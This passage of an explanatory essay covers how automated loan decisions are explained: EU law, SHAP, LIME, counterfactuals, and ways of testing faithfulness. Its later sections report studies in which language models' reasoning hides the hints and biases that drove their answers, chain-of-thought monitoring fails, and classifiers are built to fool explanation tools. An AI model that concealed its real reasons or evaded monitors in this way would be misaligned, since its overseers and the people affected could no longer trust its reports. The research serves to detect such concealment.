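The GDPR route could change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The amendment would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the changes to the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

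The member states seem to have had doubts as well. In March 2026, a draft compromise in the Council appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft with a recital that restates the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported a day later that talks could start only once Parliament had settled its own position.

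The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text. Any change to it could affect the right to an explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to Article 22 to define the decisions that a controller must explain. Controllers would have to explain fewer decisions if the change narrowed what counts as an automated decision, but not if it only made more automated decisions lawful.

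### Causes and justifications

All these laws are based on the assumption that knowing the reasons for a decision helps people contest it. Górski objects that technical explanations give people the wrong kind of reasons. The objection relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and what supports it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the legal rules and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired. A judge who consults an expert witness must also do more than write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank likewise should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit agency's score. Górski calls a list of weights a "regulatory fiction" because it lets the company comply formally while giving the consumer nothing to act on. Górski thinks the consumer should get a justification instead, and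 calls this "justifiable AI".

Górski supports this with earlier studies in which lawyers looked at texts where software had marked the passages that most influenced a classification. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the markings. This shows that a developer's tool can work badly for other people, but marked-up text is harder to interpret than some other causal explanations. Most people would know what to do with one like "Your file shows one missed payment, and without it we would have approved you."

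The objection is stronger where the cause is clear and the question is whether it should have counted. In one of Górski's examples, an applicant learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. To contest this, the applicant needs to know whether the lender may use age at all, and on what grounds it does so, which a factor's weight cannot show. But without the causal account, the applicant would not have known that age was a factor. A lender that had written a separate justification might have persuasively cited irregular income and left age out.

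To contest a decision, an applicant therefore needs both an account of what produced it and a justification they can attack. Górski reads the right to explanation as covering technical explanations and legal justification. The Court's phrase "actually applied" makes the causal account essential, because a good argument for a refusal is no use if something else caused the refusal. The causal account matters more now that language models can write such arguments. Górski suggests using them, supported by a layer of logical rules, to draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, but acknowledges that they may present false information as fact. An applicant would be very unlikely to notice that a well-written justification did not match the decision.

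### Who can use the right

Another objection is that even if explanations help, they may not help the people most harmed by automated decisions. A refused applicant has to know that the right exists, ask for the explanation, understand it and then pursue the matter, and the people most harmed often have the least time, money and confidence to do this. CK's dispute was over a €10 phone contract. She won a final judgment in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what it entitled her to, and few people would persist that long over such a small contract.

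Individual cases can help people who never bring one. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's decision binds other national courts that face a similar issue, so later claimants can rely on the result in CK's case. Claimants also don't have to do all the work themselves. CK began by complaining to the data protection authority, which can demand information from a company that a customer could not get, and the GDPR lets non-profit organisations act on people's behalf. Legislators can also remove some of the steps. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to tell refused applicants if their assessment was automated, so they at least know to ask about it. Sending the reasons with every refusal would go further, and would cost little once a lender has a system for producing them.

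These measures make the right easier to use, but they do not let one person see a pattern across applicants. The applicant can find out that a missed payment lowered their score by 60 points, but their own file does not show whether the penalty falls mainly on single parents or recent immigrants, or whether it predicts anything about repayment for those groups. Finding that out takes data on thousands of applicants, and Article 15 entitles each of them only to their own data.

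## How an explanation of a single decision is computed

How a lender explains a refusal depends on the model it used. If the model is simple enough to read, like the points formula in the leaflet, an employee can follow the calculation and report it. Researchers call such a model interpretable. Nobody can follow the calculation of a large neural network or a combination of a thousand decision trees, which researchers call a black box. The lender then needs a second method, which runs the finished model and works out an explanation of its output.

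### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether their case is one of those.

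An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly and still misdescribe how the model produced it. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an approximation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, and someone might wrongly conclude that the model itself used race.

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate than interpretable models when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table, such as a credit file. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and previous offences were as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors and that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed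 just as well, and one of them won a prize. Rudin helped develop both the three rules and the prize-winning model, so this evidence comes from someone unusually good at building interpretable models.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), however, write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. This is compatible with Rudin's claim about tables of facts, but it matters for text and images. Simple models can also be hard to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can take in a linear formula with hundreds or thousands of terms.

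Rudin accepts that readable models take more work to build and that a company can hardly charge much for a model made of three rules. She thinks the extra work costs less than a flawed model, but that only policy can solve the commercial problem. One proposal would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker one would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule looks well suited to credit scoring, because it would settle the argument about accuracy for each product. Until such a rule exists, lenders will keep buying black boxes and will have to explain their decisions.

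### A score worked by hand

Suppose a lender's model uses only two facts about an applicant. A is 1 if the applicant has a stable job and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 if they have no missed payments and 0 otherwise. An applicant needs 50 points to be approved.

Score = 20A + 30B + 40AB

The last term is a bonus for having both.

| Stable job (A) | No missed payments (B) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
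| 0 | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 90 | Approved |

The applicant has neither and scores 0. The lender compares them with a reference applicant who has both and scores 90. A feature attribution is an explanation that divides this 90-point gap among the facts ("features" in the technical literature).

The difficulty is that each fact's share depends on which one the lender changes first. If it changes the job first, the score rises by 20, and the payments then add 70. If it changes the payments first, they add 30 and the job then adds 60. Neither order has a better claim, so the lender averages them:

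- job: (20 + 60) / 2 = 40
- payments: (30 + 70) / 2 = 50

The shares add up to 90. They are called Shapley values after Lloyd Shapley, who published the method in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among the players of a game.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to approval. A stable job alone would have given the applicant 20 points and a clean payment record alone 30, neither of which would have been enough for approval. So the lender would tell them, "We would have approved you if you had had a stable job and no missed payments."

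Both explanations are true, but an applicant would act on them differently. Someone who learns that payments account for 50 points and the job for 40 would sensibly start with the payments, and might think this was enough because the pass mark is 50. But after a long effort to build a clean record, they would still score only 30. The counterfactual prevents this mistake, but it does not show that the payments weighed more than the job.

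### Shapley values with more facts

For a model with n facts, the share of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of facts in S. In the worked example, v(S) is the score after the lender changes the facts in S to the reference applicant's values. The second bracket is therefore the difference that fact i makes when the lender has already changed the facts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two facts.

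Shapley values are popular because they are the only method that meets a certain set of reasonable conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the whole gap, a fact that the model does not use must get zero, and two facts with interchangeable roles must get equal shares.

The formula takes a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with every added fact. Twenty facts give about a million sets, and fifty give more than a quadrillion. The formula also requires a value for the model's output when some facts are missing, but most models cannot run without all of them.

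Lundberg and Lee's SHAP deals with both problems. It starts from the model's average output over a set of data and averages over the values a missing fact might take. One version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the shares from a sample of the sets. It runs the model on each and fits a linear formula to the results, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. To simplify the averages, users often assume that the facts vary independently, so the software may run the model on impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

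SHAP values are easy to misread, even for a formula that only adds and subtracts. For such a formula, if the facts are independent, each fact's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average (its value minus the average). Under the leaflet formula, if the average applicant has missed half a payment, one missed payment gets a SHAP value of −30, although removing it would raise the score by 60.

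### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a linear formula with a few terms, and report its coefficients.

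LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). Here f is the black box, πₓ measures closeness to the applicant x, L is the error g makes in approximating f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

Explaining a single decision can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and are unrelated to either topic.

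The result depends on how LIME defines the neighbourhood. Suppose the lender fits a linear formula to the four possible applicants in the worked example. If all four have equal weight, the coefficients are 40 for the job and 50 for payments, the same as the Shapley values. If the one who differs from the applicant in both respects has almost no weight, the coefficients are close to 20 and 30. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual weights are chosen by rule of thumb. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves note that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The software can at least measure how well its formula fits and report this to the user.

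### Compared with whom?

The reference matters as much as the method. The table shows correct Shapley values for the same refused applicant under the same model.

| What the lender explains | Job | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Score, compared with someone who has both | 40 | 50 |
| Score, compared with someone who has a stable job but missed payments | 20 | 0 |
| Score, compared with the average of all four types, if equally common | 15 | 20 |
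| Approval (1) or refusal (0), compared with someone who has both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row explains the decision instead of the score, and the two facts become equally important because approval needs both. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found the same kind of change in standard statistical models. The most important fact, and even the direction of a fact's influence, could change depending on whether they explained a probability, its log-odds or the final yes or no.

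Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variety of versions makes the mathematical proof of uniqueness meaningless in practice. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten available facts. A version of Shapley values that accounts for correlations in the data gave shares to the other seven as well. A lender using that version could tell an applicant that their postcode had counted against them even though the model ignored postcodes. The version in the worked example, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, gave all seven a share of zero.

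Baseline Shapley needs a single reference, and *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single reference only when it is informative. For a refused applicant, someone who was only just approved would probably be more informative than an ideal customer, because the difference between the two applicants would be close to what the refused one lacked.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions on five datasets, including loan applications and real financial transactions. It estimated all eight in the same way, so that differences would come from the definitions and not the software. The versions fell into families, with similar rankings of the facts within each family, and none did best on every technical measure.

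### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions without describing the model's inner logic. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and would have approved them at £45,000. They were looking for the smallest change that gives the desired outcome. As an optimisation problem:

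minimise θ(δ) subject to h(x ⊕ δ) = y′

Here x is the applicant's data, δ is the change, x ⊕ δ is the data after the change, h is the model, y′ is the outcome the applicant wants and θ measures the size of the change. Choosing θ is hard because the facts have different units. It is not obvious whether €1,000 more income is a smaller change than six more months in a job. Rudin adds that what matters is how hard the change is for the applicant. One person may find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt and increase their savings by half, while another may find it easier to get a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender rarely knows which is easier, and the applicant may find out only by trying.

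There is often more than one counterfactual. If the pass mark in the worked example were 20, either a stable job or a clean record would be enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they can realistically change. The search normally holds everything else constant, but a new job would also change someone's income and length of employment.

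If a lender searches only for changes the applicant can make, it also filters out evidence of discrimination. "We would have approved you if you were 45 instead of 55" is useless as advice, but it may be what the applicant needs to contest the decision. It would be better to run two searches, one for advice and one for grounds to object.

The best explanation can also be hard to compute. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys known results for different models. Efficient algorithms exist for single decision trees and simple linear classifiers. For common neural networks and combinations of trees, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has ruled out. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*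 (2026) finds the same for most types of counterfactual it defines, when the model is a logical formula.

Artelt and colleagues also proved that even approximating the best change is hard in the worst case. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and added a penalty for missing the desired output to a penalty for changing the inputs. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total penalty within even an exponentially large factor of the lowest possible. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, for combinations of decision trees, and for models that compare an applicant with the most similar past cases.

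These results are about worst cases. A computer can try all the combinations of twenty yes-or-no facts, and Artelt and colleagues accept that practical shortcuts often find useful counterfactuals. But a lender with a large black box usually cannot promise that its counterfactual is the smallest possible change, so an applicant may do more than they needed to. The models that can be searched efficiently include the ones Rudin recommends, which is another argument for using them.

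### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often attribution methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often run into such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

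The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on tables, text and images. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k facts that two explanations share. Other measures count a shared fact only if it has the same rank in both explanations or pushes the output in the same direction. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, possibly because it has twenty facts per person and the COMPAS data has seven. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to that for a simpler statistical model, or worse. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP gave nearly the same rankings.

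In a second study, 25 people compared conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Many chose a method for its theory or because its paper was newer, and others chose whichever explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because an explanation that reveals something unexpected about a model will look wrong. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

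The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions. Some measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each fact, while others divide the difference between the output and a reference output among the facts. An organisation can therefore choose a convenient explanation without saying anything false. Suppose a lender's model penalises age and the lender would rather not mention this to a 55-year-old applicant. If it chooses a reference applicant who is also 55, replacing one age with the other changes nothing, so Baseline Shapley gives age a share of exactly zero, however heavily the model weighs it. A lender with several counterfactuals to choose from can likewise report only the one about income.

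The EU court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" rules out invented reasons, but probably not a true explanation that uses a flattering reference. A lender could show good faith by choosing its method and reference before it refuses anyone, using them for every applicant and stating them in the explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. This reduces some confusion for users, but the methods can agree on a misleading answer, and people who see them disagree at least know to look more closely.

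### Counterfactuals for generated text

None of these methods directly suits a chatbot, which produces open-ended text and may answer the same question differently each time. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapt counterfactuals to this case by asking which parts of a prompt give the output a particular characteristic, such as toxicity or political bias. The method runs the prompt many times, uses a second program, a classifier, to score each output for that characteristic, and combines the scores, for instance into an average. It then replaces parts of the prompt with underscores, first one at a time and then in combination, and looks for the smallest sets that move the combined score past a chosen threshold.

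One example uses the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", given 100 times to GPT-2, an old language model. The stories were negative on average but not always. Without "horrible", the average became positive, though quite a few stories were still negative. The word therefore explains the average tone but not the tone of any particular story. Someone who wanted almost no negative stories would have to set a different threshold, and might get a different explanation or none. The search is also slow, since testing each of the eight words 100 times means generating 800 more stories.

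In a larger test, two small open models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier judged the articles' political leaning. One headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate led to right-leaning articles in 8 out of 10 runs. For one of the models, replacing "Trump" with underscores reduced this number to 0, but replacing the word "to" also reduced it, to 1. The underscores themselves may have disrupted the prompt, so a single result of this kind is weak evidence of a word's influence.

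The words that appeared most often in the explanations predicted the leaning of articles generated from new headlines. For the same model, headlines full of these words produced right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms reduced the figure to 31.4%.

The lender could use this method on its chatbot without access to the language model's internals. If the chatbot discouraged a customer from applying for a loan, the lender could hide parts of the customer's message and see whether the discouragement depended on the amount requested or on a remark about being pregnant.

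## How researchers test whether an explanation is faithful and useful

A lender that has computed an explanation still has to find out whether it is any good. An explanation can have four main virtues:

- It is faithful if it matches what actually produced the outcome.
- It is stable if similar applicants, or repeated runs for the same applicant, get similar explanations.
- It is intelligible if the person who receives it can understand it.
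- It is useful if it helps that person do something, such as get approved next time or contest the decision.

These differ even for a very small model. The worked example used Score = 20A + 30B + 40AB, where A is a stable job, B is a record without missed payments, and approval requires 50 points. The applicant has neither.

| What the lender tells the applicant | How good it is |
|---|---|
| "Your score is 20A + 30B + 40AB, with A = 0 and B = 0" | Faithful, but few applicants could read it |
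| "Your income is too low" | Clear, and perfectly stable if every refused applicant hears it, but false, because the model ignores income |
| "Your payments cost you 50 points and your job 40" | Faithful and clear, but an applicant who fixes only the payments will fail again |
| "We would have approved you with a stable job and no missed payments" | Faithful, clear and useful for getting a loan, though someone contesting the rule also needs the lender's grounds for it |

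Stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, is the only desirable quality that an explanation is sometimes right to lack. If a model treats two nearly identical applicants very differently, faithful explanations of the two decisions must also differ, and making them more alike would hide a fault in the model.

### Three levels of testing

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), sorted tests by how close they come to real use. The cheapest kind involves no people; a program computes a measure of quality, such as how closely LIME's simple formula fits the model. The next kind gives people a simplified task, such as predicting what the model would decide about an invented applicant. The most expensive kind studies real users doing their own work. For example, a lender could follow refused applicants to see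 whether those who took its advice later got a loan, and whether those with a wrong entry in their file noticed it.

Most research relies on computed measures, which take less effort than studies with users. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactuals had evaluated them with users. Computed measures can establish a good deal about whether an explanation is faithful and stable, but not whether an applicant understands it.

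### Checking an explanation against the model

A deletion test replaces the facts that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values and measures how much the output changes. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change more than when the tester replaces facts at random. Suppose an applicant with a stable job and a clean payment record scores 90. Replacing the payment record with a neutral value lowers the score to 20, and replacing the job instead lowers it to 30, so an explanation that ranks the payment record first passes.

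The test can mislead when facts work together. Approval requires both facts, so for the applicant who has neither, changing one at a time would leave the decision the same, and a test that looked only at the decision would suggest that neither mattered. The output may also change because the altered input is strange, as may have happened with the underscores in the news-article prompts. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after each deletion so that it adapts to the gaps, but this tests a different model from the one that made the decision.

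In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random numbers. This destroys everything a model has learned, so an explanation of the model should change completely. Some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still produced nearly the same picture, because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects, which doesn't require a trained model. Failing this test is strong evidence that a method is unfaithful, but passing it is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation made of random noise would also pass.

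Researchers can also run an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know. Sundararajan and Najmi did this with a diabetes model and found that one version of Shapley values gave credit to seven inputs the model did not use. This is the most direct of these tests, but the known models are usually small, and a method that recovers a formula with three terms may still fail on a model made of a thousand decision trees.

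All three tests are weaker when the company being tested wants to deceive. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race while their LIME and SHAP explanations pointed to harmless facts. This worked because both methods rely partly on a model's behaviour on artificial cases. An inspector who compared the outcomes of real applicants would still have seen the discrimination.

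Later work has not solved the problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, cite a 2025 study that again manipulated SHAP and a 2021 study in which a model's developer could make its counterfactuals unreliable. They also cite their own finding that, even when the developer is honest, readers can learn nothing about how a model behaves from an attribution for a single decision unless the model is simple enough, and they cannot tell from the attribution itself whether the model is that simple.

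### Do explanations help people?

User studies mostly measure whether people can predict the model's output, whether they notice its mistakes, and whether they rely on it more. An explanation that only increases reliance is dangerous, because people will follow the model even when it is wrong.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it worked or only its output. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail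 overloaded them.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues also found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from a system about as accurate as they were.

Röber's study looked at the form of the explanation. A normal counterfactual gives a single point, for example "the predicted price would have passed €400,000 if the house had 120 square metres". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 115 to 140 square metres. Röber and colleagues randomly assigned 236 people to four groups, which got no explanation, importance scores for each fact, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Everybody estimated house prices in three rounds:

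1. Participants saw the house, the AI's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price. The interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The other two groups did not.
2. They saw only the house, and had to guess both its price and what the AI would predict. The groups did equally well.
3. They chose between giving their own estimate and letting the AI answer. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

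The abstract's claim that interval explanations are clearly superior to the other types is too strong, because the differences between types were not statistically significant. The second round also casts doubt on the claim that intervals improve understanding, since people who had understood the model should have been better at predicting it. The intervals helped people use a prediction they already had in front of them and made them more willing to hand the decision over to the model. Doing so was generally sensible here, because people made larger errors when they relied on themselves. The study does not show whether they would have noticed a bad prediction.

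Unexpectedly, men made larger errors than women and relied on the AI less, and none of the other recorded variables explained these differences. So an explanation that works on average may work much less well for some of the people who receive it. Estimating house prices is also still the middle kind of test, with volunteers who lose nothing by being wrong, whereas a refused borrower has to act on the explanation over months or years.

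### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues show how badly things can go even when an explanation is correct. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000 applies for a loan. The bank refuses and tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She works out that if her income rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year, so she plans to reapply at 34.

The bank's model may still refuse an applicant who has saved the $14,000 specified in a counterfactual explanation. The explanation applied to her as a 32-year-old earning $50,000, but by the time she has the money she is 34 and earns more. Some models, including combinations of decision trees, can have such irregular boundaries between approval and refusal that getting older, or even earning more, changes an approval back to a refusal. A bank may be unlikely to use a model like that, but the applicant can't tell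 whether it does.

She has made two assumptions that can be written exactly. Let f be the score, t the pass mark and x_C the counterfactual.

- Stability: there are lower limits l and upper limits u around x_C such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them. Small changes in age, income or anything else then do no harm.
- Monotonicity: for a fact j, f(x_C + λe_j) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where λe_j means an increase of λ in that fact alone. Saving more than the $10,000 she was short then does no harm either.

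Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative about the model only if it is stable in this sense or in a second one, which requires that the same change would also work for applicants similar to her. Either kind of stability is enough. But the stable region could be tiny, so the applicant also needs to know its size.

A proposed "explanation card" adds to the explanation a plain statement of what the reader can and cannot conclude from it. The provider of the explanation does the checking because it has access to the model. One sample card, for a model trained on old German loan data, includes advice to open a savings account and save 100 marks. It states that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, that housing and other credits make no difference, and that a new job or another dependant may change the decision.

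A second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP values to check a prediction of heart disease. On a plot of similar patients, the SHAP value for age may rise with age, which suggests that an older patient would get a higher predicted risk. But for a particular patient the prediction may fall with age, because age also changes how much the other factors contribute. The card adds a band showing how far the prediction moves when only age changes. If the band is wide, the doctor should not use the plot to infer how a patient's predicted risk would change with age.

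The proposal puts the work on the right party, and the loan card is much more useful than a bare counterfactual. However, the sample card describes a single decision tree, from which the safe region is easy to read. For a large black box, the lender might need a lot of computation and still find a region too small to be worth mentioning. A card also describes the current model, which the lender may have retrained before the applicant turns 34. Lenders could address this by promising to honour their advice for a fixed period.

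### Language models that explain themselves

A large language model can write an explanation without any of these methods. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The model generates this text in the same way as any other output, so the text is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

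*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a model's chain of thought can be unfaithful and a test for each.

| How the text misleads | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model had already settled on its answer, and the text justifies it afterwards | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
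| The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words do not describe it | Alter or remove parts of the text, and see whether the answer changes |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether the model does worse |

The planted-hint test is the most common. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) uses, researchers pick questions that the model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance, and if it switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch. A second model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint. If the model switches on 50 questions and its chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, it scores 20%.

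In an early test in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and found that models often disclosed the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), they concluded that reading a chain of thought can reveal undesired behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Training can unintentionally teach a model not to mention what influenced its answer. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from questions with hints, 75% of which were correct. Ordinary training rewarded right answers, so the model learned to follow the hints, including the wrong ones, and rarely mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training made it mention them much more often. Unfaithful reasoning text is therefore not inevitable, at least in a small, artificial setting.

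The hint test is also becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that it works only when the hints mislead the model, which happens less and less with better models. The test can't score a model that ignores every hint, even though that model's other explanations could still be false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, so a single run is weak evidence.

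### Influences that the text leaves out

Two studies from 2026 look for real facts that affect a model's decisions instead of using artificial hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications. They changed one thing at a time, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion, and compared the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others with the same finances. When the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, the model called a debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but said that good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan.

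The models differed a lot in how much they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity or gender far more often than the others, sometimes to call it irrelevant. The method tests only the influences that another language model proposes, and changing a sentence can alter more than the researchers intended. To check it, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants, and the method found 85% of these hidden biases.

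*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) used difficult medical diagnoses to test a possible defence of reasoning text, that it can mislead only when the model does not need it. According to this defence, if a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the steps must be in the text. The study counted the reasoning as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately.

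The researchers then estimated the minimum share of correct answers that a fact influenced. Suppose a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs when the case mentions the patient's sex, and in 40% when it does not. At least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of the correct answers in the first group then depended on the patient's sex, and faithful written reasoning should mention it at least that often. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed written reasoning, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it.

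The defence fails because a model may need to write out only part of a problem. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values step by step but be able to take the patient's age or sex into account without writing anything. The experiments used fairly small open models and a medically relevant influence, so they do not show that large models leave out sinister influences. The omission still matters to someone who wants to know why they got a particular diagnosis.

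### Evidence in favour

Mayne and colleagues measured something closer to what an applicant wants. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model would decide in a similar case. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from data on matters such as heart disease and income, and had 18 language models decide them and explain their decisions. Five other models then predicted the decision on the second case of each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is

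(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The score is the share of error that explanations remove. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, which gives a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that a model has a little information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

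Some of the remaining error arises because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For one model, Qwen3-32B, someone who knew its usual answers perfectly would still have scored only 77.8%. Its explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness is not the main reason for its error.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, contrary to that explanation. The predictors were also language models, so the results show that the explanations contain information, but not that an ordinary applicant could extract it.

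### Newer models write down less

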